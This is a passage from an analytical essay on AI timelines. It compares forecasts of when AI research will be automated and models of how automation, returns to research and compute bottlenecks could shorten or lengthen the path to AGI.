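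Kwa responded by building a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. The model doesn't use time horizons. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows, and people do the rest. If AI finishes its share almost instantly, research labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is twice as productive when AI does half the tasks and 100 times when it does 99%.

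A rough calculation using the middle of Kwa's ranges comes close to his result. It assumes that AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and that effective compute must grow about 17-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. On the same curve, going from 37.5% to 99% requires about 2 million times the effective compute. If algorithms improve 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches the level needed for 99% in the fall of 2031. Kwa's simulations, which also allow for diminishing returns, help from AI and slower compute growth after 2029, give a median date in the second half of 2032.

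Kwa assumes, conservatively in his view, that the trend never becomes faster than exponential unless its inputs do, that AI never automates the last fraction of the work, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the others. He concludes that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His parameters are educated guesses, and he thinks testing the model on earlier years would probably not work because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The model does not treat research taste as a separate skill, so 99% automation does not correspond exactly to either an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher.

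### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI comes close to automating all coding by early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

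| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (slightly stricter than an automated coder) | Lifland: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: in 2027 |

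The December 2025 forecasts gave later dates more because the model had changed than because of new evidence. With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, while a model published with *AI 2027* had predicted one in January 2027. About two of the five years' difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it had automated all coding. The earlier model had not properly accounted for software improvements becoming harder to find, and it had a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, the compute needed for experiments, and revised parameters each added about a year.

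*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

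In August the group reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder requires. It gave the most weight to the speed-up that AI gives human programmers. In a simple version of this method, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the speed-up in August was actually 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. Overall, the group's forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

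The largest change came on November 10, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies AI is speeding up research by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

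| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in labor that company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
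| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date becomes later if the simulations must also have a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in most simulations that reach 1.7 by November.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them use METR's estimate for a single company or that company's own reports. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the research speed-up would be about 1.2. That is no higher than the value Lifland and colleagues assume for May, so much of the reason for revising the forecast would disappear. The model gave the observation less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the observation may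 be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly accept the observation, though they say they wrote the update quickly and have not settled on an explanation for the model's failure.

Models' research taste is also uncertain. In the median simulation that matches a speed-up of 1.7, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The group's August update cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 equaled expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found no useful designs among the evaluations that models proposed. Both results could be right if models have good taste only where a clear score shows whether an idea worked. In that case, the second stage could take longer than the November forecast suggests.

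### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart and the AI Futures Project's forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released on tasks their staff gave to AI, he finds a time horizon at an 80% success rate of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools. Estimates on METR's scale, based on the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario has horizons more than 100 times as long.

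Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. METR and the *AI 2027* team had recognized this difference. Dividing the factor of 33 by ten leaves 3.3, which is less than two doublings. If real tasks followed the benchmark trend with a fixed delay, even the full factor of 33 would be about 20 months of progress at 4 months per doubling.

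Naam's second claim therefore counts more against the forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the delay is getting longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task, enough to fit a rough logistic curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
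| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Models became much better at long tasks but only a little more reliable on short ones, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, they match Naam's conclusion and suggest that the choice of success rate explains much of his disagreement with the forecasters.

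Average success rates also obscure large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Success rates could also understate progress if researchers give better models harder tasks.

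If an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of one year on tasks like OpenAI's, it would not arrive until early 2031 even if the horizon doubled every 4 months, because getting there from 16 minutes takes about 13 doublings. But Kokotajlo chose the one-year requirement for METR's tidier tasks, knowing that real ones might be harder, so applying it to real tasks probably counts the difficulty twice. The criticism is also weaker against the November forecast, which relies mainly on estimates of how much faster research is going. A company could speed up research a lot with agents that often fail, if failures are easy to detect and researchers can run many agents at once.

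Those estimates are also open to dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Epoch AI's test of six models on its own staff's work supports his general point about real tasks. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong, 2026).

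## How automated research could shorten the interval

Forecasters who expect AGI soon after automated coding assume that AI will do a growing share of the remaining research. Their argument has five steps.

1. A human-level language model can do machine learning research.
2. A company can run many copies of the model, and run them faster than people work.
3. More research effort leads to better algorithms.
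4. With better algorithms, the same computers can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
5. The research still needed for AGI therefore takes less time than people would need for it.

"Human-level" here has to mean matching people at research, but the model doesn't have to do all of the work. If it does half and people do the rest, progress still speeds up, but less than if the model did everything.

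A rough calculation shows how much labor copies of a model could provide. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model, so the compute that trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens could run it for about 4.2 trillion. A person who put thoughts into words at 100 words a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would produce about 17 million tokens a year. The compute for one training run could thus produce about 250,000 working years of text. Chinchilla was nowhere near able to do research. The real yield would also be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it and models often reason at length before they answer, but even a hundredth of that figure would be 2,500 working years.

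The best-known early version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

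Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine might improve on the last by less than the one before, which would slow progress. His argument also starts from a machine that has already passed AGI, so applying it to the interval before AGI requires assuming that AI will be good at research before it is good at everything else. In a remark included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good said that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and that people were more imaginative. A machine with those strengths would speed up some research and leave people to choose the direction of that research.

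### A constant speed-up

In the simplest case, AI speeds up progress by a fixed factor. If the remaining work would take people 5 years, doubling the speed would cut that to 2.5 years, and a tenfold speed-up would cut it to six months.

AI researchers might speed up only the software part of progress toward AGI, which would shorten the interval less than speeding up all of it. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as 80,000 Hours estimates. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and compute keeps growing as before, effective compute grows 36-fold a year instead of 12-fold. That is 1.44 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so 5 years of progress at the old pace would take about 3.5 years.

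A constant speed-up is also unrealistic over several years, because the AI doing the research would itself improve.

### Davidson's simulation of gradual automation

Tom Davidson modeled this improvement in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. There must also be enough computers to run the AI in place of everyone who does the tasks.

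Davidson's interval starts with AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, so it is not quite the interval from a human-level language model to AGI. He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

He first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks than for 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He then estimates how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run will grow. Effective compute is the product of the software's efficiency, the computation a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent.

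| Davidson's estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs and help from AI | 5 |
| Median when the inputs are uncertain | 3 |

In the simple calculation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first. Growth slows to 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to the largest run. The full model adds further bottlenecks, which lengthen the interval to 12 years. When the model also includes AI taking over more and more tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy, the interval falls to 5 years.

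The fall from 12 years to 5 is the clearest estimate of what automation contributes, and it means research goes 2.4 times as fast on average. The average isn't higher because AI does only part of the research for most of the period, and the largest gains come near the end, when it does all the work.

Davidson's estimate falls from 5 years to 3 when he runs the model many times with different inputs. The median gap in effective compute falls to about 2,000-fold, because the gap can't be very large in simulations where AGI is easy to train. He also allows for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The 10th percentile of the results is 0.8 years and the 90th is 12.5. His personal estimates for those percentiles are further apart, at 0.3 and 20 years, because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use.

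In these simulations, the interval tends to be short when AGI is easy to build. If AGI needs only a little more effective compute than today's largest runs, the gap in effective compute must be small. Developers will also still be using a small share of the world's chips when they start to cross the gap, so they can cross much of it just by using more chips. This accounts for many of the simulations that take less than a year. A forecaster who expects AGI early should usually expect a short interval too, and one who expects it late should allow for a long one.

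Effective compute has since grown faster than in Davidson's simple calculation. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Astral Codex Ten reports, a 10,000-fold gap would take just under four years to cross without additional help from AI. The size of the gap is much harder to check than the growth rate. Davidson describes the evidence for it as weak, and the approach assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020. If AGI requires a kind of learning that those methods could not have produced with any amount of compute, the gap can't be measured in effective compute. The model also assumes that data and training environments are never in short supply.

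Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence is less than a year. AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If progress were proportional to effort, efficiency would then double about every five weeks. But research usually gets harder as the easier improvements run out, so the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

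### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Davidson took up this problem again in 2025 at Forethought, a nonprofit research group. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, which he wrote with Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production. Software feedback could be the fastest because it doesn't require building a factory.

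Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* starts from the general conditions under which a positive feedback loop makes growth speed up. A savings account has a feedback loop, since the interest earns interest, but at a fixed interest rate its growth does not speed up, because the balance always takes the same time to double. For AI research, whether growth speeds up depends on a single number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

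Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. When software efficiency A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Meanwhile, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, with twice the workforce, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, and the time stays the same. If r is 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold and the time grows by a factor of 1.35. Written as an equation, the growth rate of A is

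(1/A) dA/dt = c · A^(1−1/r),

where c sets the initial pace. The exponent is positive when r is above 1, so growth accelerates. When r is below 1 it is negative, and growth slows.

Automated research can shorten the interval substantially. Suppose that five doublings of software efficiency remain before AGI, and that people would need five years to achieve them, one year for each. AI researchers that start at twice that pace would complete the first doubling in six months.

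| r | Months for each doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 4.9 years |

If r is 1, the result is the same as for a constant speed-up of 2. If r is 0.7, almost all the benefit of the faster start disappears by the end.

The number of doublings is a guess, and an error in it matters much more when r is low. If ten doublings remained instead of five, the total time at r = 2 would rise by only three months, to about 1.7 years, but at r = 0.7 it would rise to almost 27 years.

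These totals depend on several assumptions:

- AI does all the research from the start, and people add nothing.
- The amount of compute stays fixed, and a shortage of compute for experiments does not hold back the growing workforce.
- The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, and no researcher becomes more capable.
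- r stays the same throughout, however good the software gets.
- The company can use each improvement immediately, without waiting to train a new model.
- Five doublings of software efficiency are enough for AGI.

Some of these assumptions make the totals too long, because companies will probably keep buying chips and AI researchers will probably become more capable as well as more numerous. Others, especially the ones about experiments and training time, make the totals too short. r would also have to fall at some point. If it stayed at 2, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after 20.5 months.

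### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers estimate r from the history of a field. They usually fit a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on research effort and becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

For language models, Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months makes the first of these rates 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year. The value of r was then 1.5 if research effort doubled every year over the same period, or 0.75 if it doubled every six months. Even if effort doubled exactly once a year, r may not have been above 1, because Ho and colleagues' confidence interval of 5 to 14 months gives values from 2.4 down to 0.9.

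Published estimates have the same problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reviews estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates put substantial probability on values above 1, but their ranges are wide and also include values below 1.

Growth in research effort is the harder of the two rates to measure. Some estimates use the number of published papers in a field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields and academic work that companies adopt. The true r is lower than the estimate if this uncounted work grew faster than the counted papers, and higher if it grew more slowly. Even with a complete count, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computers, because companies acquired more computers at the same time as they hired more researchers. An r estimated this way would be too high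 for a workforce that grows while compute stays fixed.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for accelerating returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments over further analysis of old data. For example, an experiment could give research teams different amounts of labor but the same amount of compute, a comparison that isn't available in the historical data.

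Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) bases its forecast on values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In the example of five doublings, the effects are very uneven across this range.

| r | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1.2 years |
| 1.2 | 2 years |
| 0.4 | 49 years |

Lowering r from the median to the bottom of its range adds decades, while raising it to the top shortens the time by only about 10 months, because the first doubling takes six months whatever r is. The 49-year figure means that at such a low r, automated research on a fixed stock of computers would soon stop contributing much. It isn't a realistic forecast, since human researchers and new chips would make progress faster than that.

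Forethought's simulation has two other uncertain inputs: the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, and how far software efficiency is from its limits at that point. Forethought concludes that automated research will probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and gives about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into less than one. These years of progress are measured at the recent pace, which comes from software and compute together, though all the progress in the simulation comes from software.

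If AGI is three years of ordinary progress beyond the automation of AI research, this estimate implies a roughly 60% chance that the progress will take less than one year. The speedup would not shorten the time before AI research is automated. If that automation came four years after a human-level language model, the whole interval would be almost five years even with rapid progress afterward. Davidson's earlier estimate covers more of the interval because it includes the years in which AI does only part of the research.

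A commenter objected that the inputs to the 2025 forecast were largely guesses. The forecast's author had asked people how far AI software might surpass the human brain in efficiency, then asked others to review their answers. He replied that it was fair to say the uncertainty about this limit was much wider than in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic accelerations. The percentages are therefore best read as a summary of informed opinion. History provides some evidence about r, but none about how far software can exceed the brain's efficiency.

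### Why the interval might still last several years

Even if models can do research, progress could slow near human ability because of how they learn. In pre-training, a language model learns to reproduce what people write. As its predictions improve, its advice on law or strategy should approach the best in its training text, but the training does not directly reward doing better. A common argument holds that there is nothing special about the human level, so AI that is rapidly approaching it will probably go well past it, as chess programs did. But extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to abilities far beyond people's assumes that imitation can take a model past the people it imitates.

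The argument does not apply to skills that training rewards directly, such as predicting the next token, which models do better than people. It also does not rule out gains from speed and numbers. A million copies of a good researcher, each working many times faster than a person, could transform a field even if a person could have had every one of their ideas.

Developers have two main ways to make models more capable. One is scaffolding, which surrounds a model with programs that divide a problem into steps, pass each step to a copy of the model and let it use other software. This helps because a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token. For example, it can't divide one number with hundreds of digits by another and give the remainder in a single step, but it can if it works through the division or runs a program. The other is further training with a goal other than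 imitation, such as solving problems correctly. Both could eventually lead to superintelligence, but finding versions that are effective across most kinds of intellectual work might take years.

In terms of the five steps, better algorithms would then mostly increase the number of automated researchers, without making each one much better. Progress would be faster than with people alone. But if the missing abilities would take people 30 years to develop, a constant tenfold speed-up would still leave an interval of three years.

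A limit near human ability would delay superintelligence more than AGI, since AGI only has to match people. It could also delay AGI if some necessary abilities hardly appear in text. Learning on the job is a likely example, because people rarely write down what changed as they improved. The delay would be longer under a demanding definition of AGI, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

This case for a longer interval was stronger when models got nearly all their ability from imitation. With more reinforcement learning, models now do far better than most people at research-level mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. The limits of human text will probably matter little if most of the research still needed for AGI resembles mathematics. But if much of it resembles designing a good evaluation, models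 may have to learn it mainly from human examples, which would make an interval of several years more likely.

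## What could keep the interval long

In the earlier example, when r is 2, AI researchers double software efficiency five times in 1.4 years, but only if they never run short of computers for their experiments. Tom Davidson thinks rapid progress through software alone is plausible, but in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) he calls a shortage of compute the best objection to this view.

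Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a network will help. They have to train a model with the change to find out, which takes compute. AI systems doing this research might plan experiments better and stop failing ones early, but eventually the computers would be fully used, and extra researchers would have no computers left for their experiments. Each improvement also tends to need more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed set of computers would slow down.

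### How compute could limit progress

Economists often describe production from two inputs with this formula:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labor (from people and AI together), K is the compute available for research, and a is the weight on labor. How well labor and compute can replace each other depends on ρ, which determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a fixed supply of compute limits progress however much labor there is.

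If L and K both equal 1 today, Y is also 1. As L grows without bound while K stays fixed, L^ρ shrinks toward zero for any negative ρ, leaving only the compute term in the limit. Y therefore approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ), which is 2^(−1/ρ) when a = 0.5.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
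| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

If AGI needs five more years of software progress at today's pace, and even unlimited AI researchers could only double that pace, AGI will take at least two and a half years. If they could speed it up 32 times, AGI could take as little as about two months.

Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimated σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit of roughly 6. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the limit could be from about 2 to 100.

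Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and a forecast of automated research has to extend the formula over many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was 6 times.

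Davidson also argues that researchers mainly need experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each one takes. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same computers.

For these reasons, Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says the exact value within that range makes little difference until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, 1,000 times the labor makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

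The limit also depends on the starting point. One critic imagined a world with today's computers and a single, very slow AI researcher. Someone there who set a to 0.5 and ρ to −0.2 would conclude that adding researchers could never make progress more than 32 times as fast, although today's companies almost certainly exceed that. Using a = 0.5 for the present assumes that labor and compute are now about equally scarce, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

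In practice, K will also grow. The limit is proportional to K, so a company that triples its research compute also triples the limit. A shortage of compute is therefore a stronger argument against getting to AGI in a few months than against getting there in a few years.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. σ is high if companies responded by using much more compute per employee, since that would mean the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other, and low if compute per employee hardly changed.

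The first version of the estimate counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labor could make up for a shortage of compute, and whether progress accelerates would depend on the returns to research.

The second version counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though compute got cheaper. On this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

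The two versions lead to opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but it did. The second has worse data because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments stayed constant, although that number is one of the inputs they were studying. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

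One argument in Davidson's note, published a few months before these estimates, applies to the second version. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of large experiments the world could run fell considerably. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed down, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time.

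Larger training runs may also have caused some of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that better algorithms for pre-training were worth 2.5 times as much compute each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

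C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing until T grows. An automated workforce might then discover excellent algorithms years before anyone had enough chips to benefit from them.

More recently, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labor and K is compute. The model sets no hard limit on progress, but ten times the labor makes it only 3.5 times as fast unless compute grows too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them. When he counts that compute separately, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

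According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of the question changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the answer. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

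### Steps that AI does not speed up

Even with plenty of compute, the slowest steps limit how fast research can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, making it about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

Choosing problems is one step that may be hard to automate, and Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of research taste as a reason human labor could remain scarce.

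Long training runs are another likely obstacle. A run that takes three months on the available chips will take that long however fast the researchers think. More efficient software can shorten it, but a company may prefer to use the gain to train a bigger model.

Some results also take a lot of time and computing power to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making existing models cheaper to run, which researchers can test quickly, than with designing new kinds of networks. A new design might work well in a small model and fail in a large one, so the only convincing test may be another long training run.

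The same limit applies to coding. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this is not 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models he considers imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

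The usual reply is that the share of work only people can do will keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of research. Each 1% improvement in technology makes AI more efficient at the tasks it already does and also reduces the share that only people can do by a fixed percentage. In the 100-day project, automating half of the remaining 20 days of work at the same tenfold speed would make the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Speeding up the first 80 days 100 times instead of 10 would make it 4.8 times as fast. So which tasks AI still cannot do probably matters more to a forecast than how fast it does the others. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

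Progress may come in bursts if AI is better at improving some parts of the software than others. Suppose training a model involves two calculations that use the same amount of compute. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute but can't improve the other, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

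*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, but the rest is harder to reach. Agents could likewise contribute a lot soon after a company starts using them, and much less later. A better model might solve harder problems, but someone who extrapolates linearly from the first burst of progress will expect AGI too soon.

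### Whether AGI needs new ideas

Some critics think language models lack something essential that making current methods more efficient won't supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence and that AI needs to learn how the world works from more than text. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalize unreliably beyond their training data and that AGI will need other methods alongside them. Skeptics on online forums often make the narrower point that models still do not learn on the job, or from a few examples, nearly as well as people do.

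If these critics are right, automated coding would shorten the interval much less. Suppose people would need ten years to get models to learn continually, with two years spent on coding and testing and eight on finding the right approach. Making the coding and testing ten times faster would cut the total to 8.2 years. To shorten it substantially, AI would have to help find the approach.

Cunningham and colleagues take a similar possibility seriously. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Feedback could speed up the narrow ones while the broad ones improve slowly, perhaps because good data for them are scarce. Models might then solve famous problems in mathematics but remain mediocre at less self-contained work, in which case they would not meet most demanding definitions of AGI.

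Daniel Kokotajlo replies that old and new paradigms do not differ as clearly as this. Recent history partly supports him. In 2022, a skeptic could reasonably have said that a model trained to imitate text would never reason reliably through a long problem. Developers then added reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. They still started from a pre-trained language model, so it is hard to say whether this was a new paradigm or an improvement on the old one. Continual learning might arrive in the same way.

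Narrow progress could also lead to a broad advance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores might come across an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning while people use it.

But a method for learning on the job would have to work where feedback is late and unclear, which makes it harder to test than training on problems with checkable answers. The reply shows that adding a missing ability need not mean starting from nothing, but it gives much less reason to expect the ability by a particular date.

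### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already contributes enough to research to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

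| Quantity | Value used |
|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1 |
| Increase in research effort per point of AI capability | Unknown |
| Points of capability gained per unit rise in the natural log of software efficiency | 6.5 |

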